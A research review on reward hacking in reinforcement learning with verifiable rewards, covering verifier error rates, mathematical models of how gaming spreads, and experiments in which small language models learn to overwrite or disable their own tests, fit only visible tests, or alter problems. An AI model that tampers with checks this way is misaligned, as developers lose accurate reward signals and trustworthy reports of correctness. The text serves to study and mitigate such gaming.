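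### Searching a verifier for errors

Audits of ordinary outputs can miss errors that no model has yet triggered. Fuzzing, a standard software testing method, looks for these errors by feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for arithmetic answers, code and tool calls (structured requests to other software).

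The fuzzer starts from tasks with known answers and alters the answers in planned ways, so each altered output is already labeled correct or incorrect. A typical alteration puts the right number early in the text and a different one at the end. The verifier under test and a stricter version both check every output. Outputs that pass the verifier under test but fail the stricter version point to possible loopholes, and the fuzzer can alter them further to find more.

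Ray's deliberately flawed verifiers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematical answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs, averaged over ten runs. The strict versions accepted none. These percentages depend on the bugs Ray planted and the mix of cases the fuzzer generated, so they don't estimate how often real verifiers fail. They are more useful for comparing repairs. In mathematics, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the accepted wrong answers from 100 of 120 to 28, and a tighter numerical comparison removed the rest.

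Ray also tested existing software. Math-Verify, a popular open-source matcher, accepted 10 of 60 wrong cases. All 10 contained the right value somewhere in the text but had no properly marked final answer. Whether accepting them is a bug depends on whether the developer meant to require one. A stricter matcher accepted none of the 60 but could interpret only 76 of the 100 test cases, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third program, which checks the format of tool calls, accepted no wrong cases only because it could not read any of them.

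Random search through a fixed pool of answer templates found a loophole in the flawed verifiers within four queries in all 100 trials, for both mathematics and tool calls. A simple learning algorithm that chose among templates reached an average reward of 0.97 on mathematics, while only 17% of its answers were correct. However, Ray did not train a language model, and every template was available from the start, whereas a model in training would first have to write such an answer itself.

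### Fixed outputs and a changing policy

All these audits measured verifiers on particular outputs, but training changes the outputs. Huang and colleagues found that matchers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 68% of a weaker generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. Neither comparison followed a single model through training. Zhang and colleagues tracked a 9-billion-parameter model over 80 training steps and saw no similar change. On the tasks where they had written extra tests, those tests rejected about 19% of passing patches throughout. But the extra tests caught only about a quarter of the known false positives, so they could have missed a change in the rest.

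Audits are also much smaller than training runs. If a policy initially triggers a loophole once in 10,000 outputs, an audit of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of missing it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run produced about 5.3 million outputs. A run of that size would trigger the loophole about 530 times, even if rewarding it never made it more common.

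## Does theory predict a gradual rise or a sudden one?

A loophole that the policy triggers once in 10,000 outputs does little harm if it stays that rare. Mathematical models of RLVR predict how training changes that rate, and the predictions depend on the kind of error the checker makes. Random errors mostly slow learning. When the policy can repeat an error, gaming grows smoothly, but its rate can stay near zero for most of a run and then climb over a short stretch.

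### Random errors and the index J

Suppose a verifier errs at random, with a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) for wrong answers and a fixed false-negative rate (FNR) for correct ones. A correct rollout then earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns FPR. Only the difference between these averages tells the policy which kind of answer to prefer:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

With an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10%, correct rollouts receive an average reward of 0.9, wrong ones receive 0.2, and J is 0.7. If half the rollouts in a group are correct, the group's average reward is 0.55. Subtracting that average leaves correct rollouts at +0.35 and wrong ones at −0.35. A perfect verifier would give +0.5 and −0.5, so the errors reduce the signal to 70% of its full size.

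Real verifiers differ widely on this index. Gupta and Joshi report error rates on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, for a J of about 0.50.

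GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In a large group, the average advantage of a correct rollout therefore exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to derive how the probability of a wrong answer, w, changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, the equation is

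dw/dt = −η (J/σ) [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If J is 0, the policy drifts at random. If J is below 0, wrong answers take over. Noise above the threshold changes how long learning takes but not where it ends. By this account, a verifier with a J of 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

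This threshold separates verifiers from one another. A run with J fixed at 0.3 never crosses it, so the result doesn't predict a jump partway through training.

Rad and colleagues tested the threshold on Python problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They treated the unit tests as correct and flipped their verdicts at chosen rates. Each condition had five runs of 1,410 steps on 10,239 problems, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

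| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the collapse was larger than predicted, since a J so close to zero should have caused only a slow decline. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and received no reward. That would add false negatives and push J further down. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

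### Why false positives cost more here

Two of the conditions had the same J of 0.3, but the one with only false positives gained 1.8 points and the one with only false negatives gained 3.2. The standard deviation, σ, can explain the difference. When about 13% of answers are correct, a verifier that makes only false negatives rarely gives rewards, and σ is about 0.19. A verifier that makes only false positives rewards most wrong answers, and σ is about 0.44. J/σ is therefore 1.56 with false negatives and 0.68 with false positives, so learning should start about 2.3 times as fast with false negatives.

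Small groups weaken this effect. If every problem were equally hard, about 73% of eight-rollout groups in the false-negative condition would contain no reward, so the policy would learn nothing from them. Allowing for this reduces the predicted advantage from 2.3 times to about 1.25 times.

Rad and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how quickly the remaining error shrinks at the end of training. In their equations, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a correct answer, and only to 1/t if it sometimes does. By that reasoning, the run with only false positives should have done better, but it did worse.

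The formula also predicts that, at equal J, false negatives do more damage than false positives once more than half of the answers are correct. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters faster than false positives did on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. That would fit the formula if the models already solved most of the problems. So false positives do not always do more damage at equal J.

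The same experiment is some evidence against the claim that noise affects only speed. Sampling more rollouts per problem did not close the accuracy gap between noisy and clean training. This is only a partial test, because more rollouts make each update more precise but don't give the policy more updates.

A KL penalty gives another reason to expect a lasting gap. It pulls the policy back towards its starting point, and Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where this pull balances the reward. A smaller J weakens the push from the reward, which also lowers the final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi use this result to help explain the losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, where random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in training with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data.

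### How much random flipping can a policy tolerate?

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. For a chosen share of problems, they reversed the reward of every rollout. With 40% of problems reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. With 50% reversed, where J is 0, training failed.

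The 40% result is better than the theory predicts. J was only 0.2, so learning should have taken about five times as long, yet performance had levelled off within 150 steps. The model may have needed little information from the rewards. When Lv and colleagues also rewarded phrases typical of careful reasoning without checking answers, accuracy still peaked at 70.21% before declining.

Some of the gain may also come from having benchmark problems in the training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the training data of a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, included MATH-500. On newly generated arithmetic problems, that model improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random ones and collapsed with inverted ones. These results are much closer to what the sign of J predicts.

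Tolerance of poor rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi note that in experiments by Lv and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30% of problems, although the resulting J of 0.4 predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links tolerance to how well a model already handles a type of task. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated poor rewards in mathematics, but neither Qwen nor Llama improved with them on hard logic problems. J describes only the verifier, so it can't account for these differences between models and tasks.

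How errors are grouped also matters. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 374 short programming problems and scored it on 90 others by the average share of tests passed. When they reversed every result in a group at once, scores late in training, around step 250, stayed within 1 point of the average of 0.890 without flips for flip rates up to 20%, and fell about 2 points at 30%. Each setting had three to six runs, and the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

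Reversing 10% of individual rollouts lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 over two runs, compared with 0.891 over six runs when 10% of whole groups were reversed. Lv and colleagues had flipped whole problems because they thought individual flips would have little effect, but the individual flips did more damage. Reversing a whole group turns every advantage A into −A, so the average signal at flip probability p is (1 − 2p)A, or JA. Reversing single rollouts scrambles the within-group ranking that GRPO learns from.

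Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but their design can't show which is worse. For each group, one random draw decided whether to turn all passes into failures, and another decided whether to turn all failures into passes. If only one of these changes was made, whichever it was, every rollout in the group got the same reward and the policy learned nothing from that group.

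A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them. Subtracting FPR from each reward and dividing by J gives a corrected reward that averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Cai and colleagues propose a correction of this kind and a second one that needs only the false-negative rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies chance variation, so the first correction becomes unreliable close to the threshold. The second raised a test score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format, but gains with real verifiers were 1.2 to 2.8 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. They point out that nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

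### When gaming earns the same reward as a correct answer

J averages over all wrong answers and treats each as equally likely to pass. A loophole breaks this assumption, because some wrong answers always pass and the rest never do. A simple model of a loophole has one task with three possible outputs. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to the correct output and to the one that games it, and 0 to the one that fails.

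The replicator equation, borrowed from evolutionary biology, is the simplest rule for how their probabilities change. Each output grows at a rate equal to its own reward minus the average reward. If c is the probability of the correct output and h that of the gaming output, the average reward is c + h, and

dc/dt = c(1 − c − h)

dh/dt = h(1 − c − h)

The probabilities of correct and gaming outputs grow by the same percentage at every moment, so their ratio never changes. If a task starts at 10% correct and 1% gaming, gaming makes up 1/11 of outputs, or about 9%, once the failing outputs have disappeared. If it starts at 0.1% correct and 1% gaming, gaming ends at 10/11, or about 91%.

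The initial gaming rate is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often the policy finds a correct answer. J also starts at about 0.99 in both cases, because the verifier initially accepts only about 1% of wrong outputs. As the failing output disappears, the remaining wrong outputs all exploit the loophole, so the false-positive rate approaches 100% and J falls towards zero.

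Whether gaming appears to increase also depends on the measure. On the task that ends at 9%, the gaming rate rises ninefold, but the false-positive share stays at 9% from the first step because training makes correct and incorrect accepted outputs more common in the same proportion.

Rad and colleagues obtain the replicator rule for updates that limit the KL divergence from the current policy at each step. Plain softmax gradients behave differently. A softmax turns a set of adjustable scores into probabilities, and the gradient for each score is proportional to that output's current probability. The more likely of two equally rewarded outputs therefore gains faster. In an appendix, Moya and colleagues work through the same three outputs and find

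d/dt log(h/c) = (1 − c − h)(h − c)

Gaming's share of accepted outputs grows if gaming starts out more likely than the correct output, and shrinks if it starts out less likely. Solving these equations until the verifier accepts 99% of outputs gives much more extreme results than the replicator rule.

| Correct at start | Gaming at start | Gaming share of accepted outputs, replicator | Gaming share of accepted outputs, plain softmax |
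|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% | 99.9% |

GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed in this model but not these shares. The shares do depend on how varied the gaming is. If the initial 1% consisted of a hundred different wrong programs, each would start at 0.01% and gain very slowly under plain softmax. A single trick that the policy repeats in the same form has a large advantage over a collection of unrelated bugs.

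Both versions treat each task in isolation, but a language model uses the same parameters for every task. An update that makes the policy more likely to overwrite the tests on one problem will probably make it more likely to overwrite them on others. Correct solutions have less in common across problems, because each problem needs a different one.

For example, suppose a policy trains on many tasks it can hardly ever solve honestly, and these raise its general tendency to game. On the task that started at 10% correct and 1% gaming, the odds of gaming over a correct answer are one to ten. If the shared tendency adds 3 to the natural logarithm of those odds, it multiplies them by about 20, making them two to one. Under plain softmax, the task's own updates would have suppressed gaming before this shift, but now they reinforce it, so gaming has spread to a task on which the policy was doing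 well. It is therefore important to measure how scarce correct answers are in actual training runs.

### Why steady growth can look sudden

These equations all describe smooth change, but a smooth process can still produce a curve that looks abrupt. Suppose the log-odds of gaming, log[g/(1 − g)], where g is the gaming rate, rise by 0.1 at every step, starting from a gaming rate of 0.09%. While gaming is rare, the rate grows by about 10.5% per step and doubles roughly every seven steps.

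The gaming rate stays below 1% for about 24 steps, then reaches 10% near step 48, 50% near step 70 and 90% near step 92. A single step near the middle adds 2.5 percentage points, more than the first 24 steps combined. Someone who sampled 200 rollouts at each of the early steps would usually find one gaming rollout or none, and might conclude that gaming began around step 30, even though the underlying process has been the same since the start.

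The 44 steps from 10% to 90% would be 4.4% of a 1,000-step run. That counts as sudden under the relative rise time defined earlier, even though the log-odds rose at a constant rate. A steep curve alone is therefore not evidence that the policy suddenly discovered a loophole or changed its strategy.

GRPO with plain softmax gradients can produce a much steeper curve. Rad and colleagues give an exact solution for how the accepted output replaces the rejected one when the verifier makes no random errors. The solution also applies when the verifier accepts only the gaming output. If gaming again starts at 0.09% and the learning rate is set so that both curves reach 50% at the same step, they compare as follows.

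| Gaming rate | Log-odds rising by 0.1 a step | GRPO with plain softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | Step 0 | Step 0 |
| 1% | Step 24 | Step 49 |
| 10% | Step 48 | Step 65 |
| 50% | Step 70 | Step 70 |
| 90% | Step 92 | Step 76 |

The rise from 10% to 90% now takes about 11 steps instead of 44. Each update depends on how likely the gaming output already is, so growth is very slow at first and then accelerates. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards partly offsets this early slowness.

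### When gaming displaces correct answers

*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the September 2026 analysis by Moya and colleagues, replaces the three separate outputs with a policy whose parameters affect every output. It assumes a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer and a policy that follows the exact gradient of the average reward in continuous time. Its main quantity is the hacked share, q, which equals the false-positive share.

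The analysis divides outputs into correct (G), gaming (H) and rejected (N). For each group, a vector s gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the logarithm of that group's probability fastest. The hacked share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the direction that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours gaming over correct answers. For example, learning to produce a complete program in the required format might help a policy pass with a hard-coded answer more than with a real solution. The term can also be negative, in which case learning to be correct works against gaming.

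The second term, hack bias, is never negative. It arises because outputs that game the checker contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs. A larger share therefore strengthens the hack bias, which favours further growth in that share. But the directions change as the policy learns, so growth at one step doesn't guarantee growth at the next.

In the three-output softmax model, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share q grows only if it is above 50%. This is the earlier result that the more likely accepted output takes over. If shared parameters changed the leakage to −0.2 without changing the hack bias, the threshold would fall to 10%, and a hacked share between 10% and 50% could grow instead of shrinking.

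A policy can give more correct answers even as its hacked share grows. Suppose the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted outputs rises from 20% to 30%. Correct answers then increase from 40% to 42% of all outputs. If the hacked share rises to 40% instead, correct answers fall to 36%. Correctness declines only when the hacked share grows enough to outweigh the higher acceptance rate.

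Moya and colleagues saw both patterns in a simulated learner. When the hacked share began at 10%, correctness and reward both improved. When it began at 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and when it began at 50%, correctness fell throughout the recorded period. The 30% case is a problem for developers because early checks would have shown real progress before the decline.

They also trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on a set of examples in which 30% were correct, 30% gamed the verifier and 40% were rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted an average of 99.4% of answers to test prompts over five runs,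 but only 2.2% were correct.

Because the examples contained equal amounts of correct and gaming answers, the three-output model would give neither an advantage at the start. Copying the hint probably displaced correct answers because the same behavior works on every prompt, while a correct answer requires applying the rules each time. The experiment shows how gaming can take over once a policy can produce both kinds of answer. It provides little evidence about how a policy discovers a loophole, since the researchers trained the model to use this one. They also measured progress only at rounds 0, 5, 10 and 20, which is too few points to tell a gradual change from a sudden one.

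The training log would not have revealed the decline, because it would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Moya and colleagues also argue that even a monitor that knows some accepted answers are wrong can't be sure of identifying which ones from the log. They add that no adjustment based only on the log is guaranteed to reduce gaming without also reducing correct answers, because swapping the labels "correct" and "gamed" would leave the log unchanged.

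These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every possible task. A monitor that knows something about the task may still do well, and even a few outside checks can help. Moya and colleagues audited some accepted answers and added a correction that made the gaming answers they found less likely, while aiming to preserve the growth in acceptance. On the digit task, 97.2% of test answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer during training, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

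### Chance and discovery

All these equations describe the average update, so they leave out the luck involved in finding a loophole. In the log-odds example, gaming begins to grow at step 0. But if 0.09% of rollouts involve gaming, more than 99% of eight-rollout groups contain none, and those groups can't reinforce it. In an actual run, gaming can't begin to grow until the policy happens to sample the loophole. Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift, in which chance changes how common a rare gene is. Two runs with identical settings could therefore begin to game at quite different steps, even if their curves look alike from then on.

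The models also differ on how a loophole grows after the policy finds it, because each describes a somewhat different algorithm. Rad and colleagues include GRPO's normalisation in their equations but assume that errors are random. Moya and colleagues allow errors that the policy can repeat but use the plain reward gradient. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory that combines repeatable errors with group-relative updates. Until there is one, researchers have to measure the speed of the rise in real runs.

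## When a model can tamper with its tests, how fast does gaming take over?

Researchers can measure how fast gaming spreads when a policy can change its own tests, because they can rescore each answer with a copy of the tests that the policy can't alter. In several experiments of this kind, small models went from almost no gaming to mostly gaming within about 100 steps. Other models never did, and in one experiment gaming took over in only six of ten runs with the same settings.

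### From 0.09% to most rollouts

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The model wrote its code without reasoning first, and that code could replace the code that tested it. The prompt mentioned how the testing would happen but didn't say that the model could interfere with it. A submission earned 3 points for passing whichever tests ran and 0.5 for compiling, so a correct answer and a gaming one both earned 3.5. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 16 problems, 256 in total.

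In the researchers' first version of the experiment, from 2025, Qwen3-4B gamed the tests or tried to in only 0.09% of rollouts before training. In all three 200-step runs without countermeasures, gaming rollouts began to outnumber correct ones, typically after 80 to 100 steps. After training, the model gamed the tests on about 79% of held-out attempts. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway, so it tampered about 93% of the time. In some runs, these correct answers with needless tampering became less common towards the end, and wrong answers replaced them.

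The model probably found the loophole early in those 80 to 100 steps. At a rate of 0.09%, with 256 rollouts per step, an attempt appears about once every four steps, and the chance of seeing none in the first 20 steps is about 1%. Some early attempts would have failed, but most of the delay must have come from the behaviour growing slowly after the policy had first sampled it.

A variant of the later experiment is consistent with this. Wong and colleagues gave points in proportion to the number of tests passed, instead of giving 3 points only when every test passed. Gaming took over slightly later, though the difference was not statistically significant. The first gaming rollout came no later than before, but the time between that rollout and the takeover grew. Partial credit raised the average reward in each group, so the first 50 gaming rollouts had smaller advantages.

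### Ten runs with the same settings

In the 2026 experiment, Wong and colleagues trained the model for 400 steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. They counted a run as gaming once gaming rollouts outnumbered correct ones. This threshold is lower than half of all rollouts because the model was solving only about 35% of problems when gaming began.

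All ten runs on the standard problems met this definition. The researchers then trained on an easier set of the same size, where the model initially scored 49% instead of 20%. Only six of these ten runs gamed, and takeover came about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easy runs to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the other four were not just slow to start.

With ten runs in each condition, a split as uneven as ten against six would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But Wong and colleagues saw the same trend in runs where a monitor penalised suspected gaming, so chance is a less likely explanation.

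GRPO's scoring may explain why easier problems help. If one rollout in a group of 16 games the tests and the other 15 fail, the gaming rollout gets an advantage of +3.87. If eight of the other 15 are correct, the gaming rollout and the correct ones each get +0.88. On easier problems, training therefore reinforces gaming less and solving the task more. In the three-output model described earlier, a small early lead for either behaviour can grow, which could explain why identical settings led to such different outcomes.

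### Failed attempts, a retreat and a takeover

Gaming took a less direct path in two other small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) chose these models because they came out before RLVR became a routine part of training, so any gaming was unlikely to be left over from earlier reinforcement learning. The setup was otherwise close to that of Wong and colleagues, with medium and hard LeetCode problems, the same rewards and 256 rollouts per step. In runs of 200 steps, both models went through the same three phases with all five random seeds.

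For about the first 10 steps, the models tried to replace the tests in a large fraction of rollouts, but most attempts failed because the replacement tests still checked the answer and the models' solutions didn't pass them. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped tampering and tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they went back to replacing the tests, this time with versions that checked nothing, and gaming dominated the rest of training.

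The shape of this curve depends on whether researchers count failed attempts at gaming. The rate of successful gaming stays low and then climbs, while the rate of all attempts starts high, falls and then climbs again. A developer who looked at all attempts around step 20 might have concluded that training was eliminating gaming.

Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what a passing output looks like from their honest attempts in the middle phase, which made their later gaming more effective. They did not test this idea, and a simpler process could produce the same pattern. Nearly all the early replacements failed, so GRPO made tampering less likely overall. The few replacements that checked nothing always earned the full reward, so they could go from rare to common while the others disappeared.

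After training, Wu and Tang measured gaming on held-out LeetCode problems with the loophole open, and how many problems each model could solve with it closed.

| Model | Gaming rate | Solved after training with the loophole | Solved after training without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% | 11.5% | Not reported |
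| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 14.0% | Not reported |

Phi-4-mini almost stopped solving LeetCode problems, but it kept most of its programming ability. It solved 57.3% of HumanEval's short Python problems after training with the loophole, compared with 68.2% after training without it. Much of the drop on LeetCode therefore probably came from a habit tied to that kind of prompt.

The result for Qwen3-4B nearly matches the 79% from the first experiment by Wong and colleagues. This is a useful replication, but the two setups are so similar that it provides little evidence about other settings.

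Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B often tried to tamper from the first step, whereas Qwen3-4B almost never did, and gaming took over much later in Qwen3-4B. But Deng and colleagues, who used a similar loophole with Qwen3 models, found that a higher starting rate did not always bring an earlier takeover, and that the timing varied between repeated runs with the same settings.

### Do scarce correct answers cause the takeover?

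Wu and Tang argue that the models returned to gaming because they could earn so little reward honestly. They first tested this by replacing the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never reached the third phase, but Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and still went back to gaming.

Easier problems could change training in other ways, such as by making the answers shorter. The second test therefore kept the easy and medium problems and capped the number of correct answers the policy could learn from at each step. Wu and Tang lowered this cap, C, from 50 to 40, 30, 20 and 10. In both models, each reduction tended to shorten the honest phase and make gaming take over sooner. With a cap, gaming took over even in Phi-4-mini, where it never had on these problems without one.

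This is good evidence that the balance between the two behaviours matters, since the problems were the same at every cap. It is weaker evidence about the effect of scarce correct answers in ordinary training, because the cap applied only to correct answers. With C at 10, correct answers could make up no more than 4% of the 256 rollouts behind an update, while gaming answers were unlimited, so the cap itself favoured gaming. Limiting both kinds of answer equally would help separate the effect of having few correct answers from the effect of giving gaming an advantage.

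### How a few gaming examples change later training

In these experiments, the researchers did not give the models examples of gaming to train on. But developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, many of them written by a stronger model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a few of those examples game the tests.

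The task comes from the arithmetic game Countdown. The model has to combine several given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. One file contains the problem and a space for the answer, and another contains the program that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can change either one.

The verifier reward comes from running the files the model returns. A separate program calculates the true reward by checking the model's expression against the original numbers and target. Khalifa and colleagues recorded the true reward throughout training but never used it to update the policy. Comparing the two rewards gives the gaming rate without a model judge or human reader.

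The researchers trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. Training took about 625 steps, with five passes through 4,000 problems in batches of 32. When the models went straight into reinforcement learning, two of the eight, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to game the checker. The other six improved at the arithmetic.

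Khalifa and colleagues then gave those six models supervised training on 15,599 examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only examples that passed the checker, as many developers do. But o4-mini had sometimes changed the checker when it couldn't find an answer, so about 1.2% of the examples, or roughly 190, contained gaming.

The models still almost never gamed their tests at the start of reinforcement learning. Within 100 steps, gaming was rising in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and it later peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. In a final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B gamed more than 96% of the time, but gaming had not necessarily grown since the peak, because the rate can depend on how the model's output is sampled. Qwen2.5-7B gamed 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most likely next word, and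 85.0% with the random sampling typical of training.

The gaming examples were probably responsible. In a control run, the researchers removed them from the supervised data and trained Qwen2.5-7B again in the same way. Gaming stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the problems.

This result also complicates the argument about scarcity, because it shows that gaming can displace correct answers a model is able to find. Qwen2.5-7B could learn to solve most of these problems, yet after seeing a few gaming examples it produced fewer correct answers as gaming spread. True reward also fell in Qwen3-8B as gaming began. In the two models that learned to game without examples, however, gaming began when true reward had stopped improving, as Wu and Tang's explanation would predict, so a shortage of correct answers may still help gaming start.

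The number of gaming examples mattered less than their share of the data. Khalifa and colleagues also tested sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were gaming examples. Llama-3.2-3B ended at a gaming rate of about 80% with all three. The 5% set had only 100 gaming examples, fewer than the larger set that had left the model's gaming rate below 20%. But it also had far fewer correct examples, so the model may have started reinforcement learning with less skill at the arithmetic. Among the three 2,000-example sets, a larger share of gaming examples generally led to an earlier rise in gaming.

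Gaming examples did not increase gaming in every model. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-3B reached a gaming rate of about 60%. When it first had supervised training with 5% gaming examples, the rate levelled off at about 19%. The other 95% were correct examples, which may have protected it. With 10% or 20% gaming examples, the rate was around 50%.

The examples also influenced the kind of gaming. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's examples, almost always disabled the checker. Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered gaming by itself, left the checker alone and changed the problem to fit an answer it could reach.

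Khalifa and colleagues show one training curve for each model. Wong and colleagues ran a single model ten times on easy problems with identical settings, and the runs split six to four, so some of the differences between the models in *Countdown-Code* could be due to chance. The finding that two of eight models gamed without prior examples is therefore only a rough guide to how common such gaming is.

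### How sudden is the takeover?

The relative rise time defined earlier is hard to estimate accurately from the published curves, because Wong and colleagues plot the mean of ten runs, smoothed over ten steps, and Khalifa and colleagues also smooth their curves.

The milestones from the first experiment on Qwen3-4B allow a rough estimate instead. Gaming started at or below 0.09% and overtook correct answers after 80 to 100 steps, when it was probably around 35% of rollouts. If the log-odds of gaming rose at a steady rate, they increased by about 0.06 to 0.08 per step, and the rise from 10% to 90% of the final level took about 55 to 70 steps. That is around 30% of a 200-step run, which falls between sudden and gradual by the rough cut-offs suggested earlier. The same rise would be about 15% of a 400-step run.

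The real rise could have been much steeper. If gaming followed the exact solution for GRPO with plain softmax gradients and took over at step 90, the rise would last only about 14 steps, or 7% of a 200-step run, which would count as sudden. The starting rate and the takeover step are consistent with both this rise and the slower one, so we would need the gaming rate at each step of individual runs to tell which occurred.

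Gaming probably took more steps to take over in *Countdown-Code* than in the LeetCode experiments. Khalifa and colleagues describe it as nearly total within a few hundred steps in the two models most affected. A 200-step rise, for example, would be 32% of the run. The learning rate was less than a twentieth of that in the LeetCode experiments, so a slower rise is not surprising. Comparing raw step counts between studies could therefore be misleading.

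In Wu and Tang's experiments, gaming began its final rise around step 25, an eighth of the way through training. Even if that rise was gradual, a developer who first checked for gaming at step 100 would probably have missed most of it.

### Are these loopholes too artificial?

A well-run training system would not let a model rewrite its own tests. Wu and Tang present their setup as a controlled testbed that simulates a mistake in file permissions. They deliberately gave the models access to the tests but never prompted them to use that access. They leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models or other kinds of tampering.

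Khalifa and colleagues make a stronger case for realism. They point out that researchers have already documented models tampering with tests in industrial training, and that o4-mini produced the gaming examples in their data without being asked to. They also argue that some simplification is necessary because, in large software tasks, the true reward takes a lot of resources to measure and is often a matter of judgement, which makes it hard to trace gaming to a particular training decision.

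They also tested whether the habit carried over to other problems. On HumanEval, they used a language model to judge how many of the answers that passed the visible tests were gamed. The rate rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Instead of altering the checker, the models now wrote code that fitted only the visible tests. On harder LeetCode problems, the rates after training were only 10% to 14%. The HumanEval prompts used the same two-file format as the training tasks, which may have helped the habit carry over.

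Wong and colleagues stress that they did not prompt or fine-tune Qwen3-4B to game the tests, and that gaming never earned more reward than a correct answer. They acknowledge that they studied only one model and that loopholes in deployed systems are likely to be more varied and harder to label.

Their prompt mentioned the testing code, so the model might have thought it was supposed to supply some. In the first version of the experiment, the researchers tried a prompt that explained more fully how the tests worked. The model still learned to game them, but its final rate was about 21% instead of 79%. This was a single run, so the difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the model being partly confused about the task. Confusion would not explain why gaming became so much more common during training, since the model had almost never done it beforehand.

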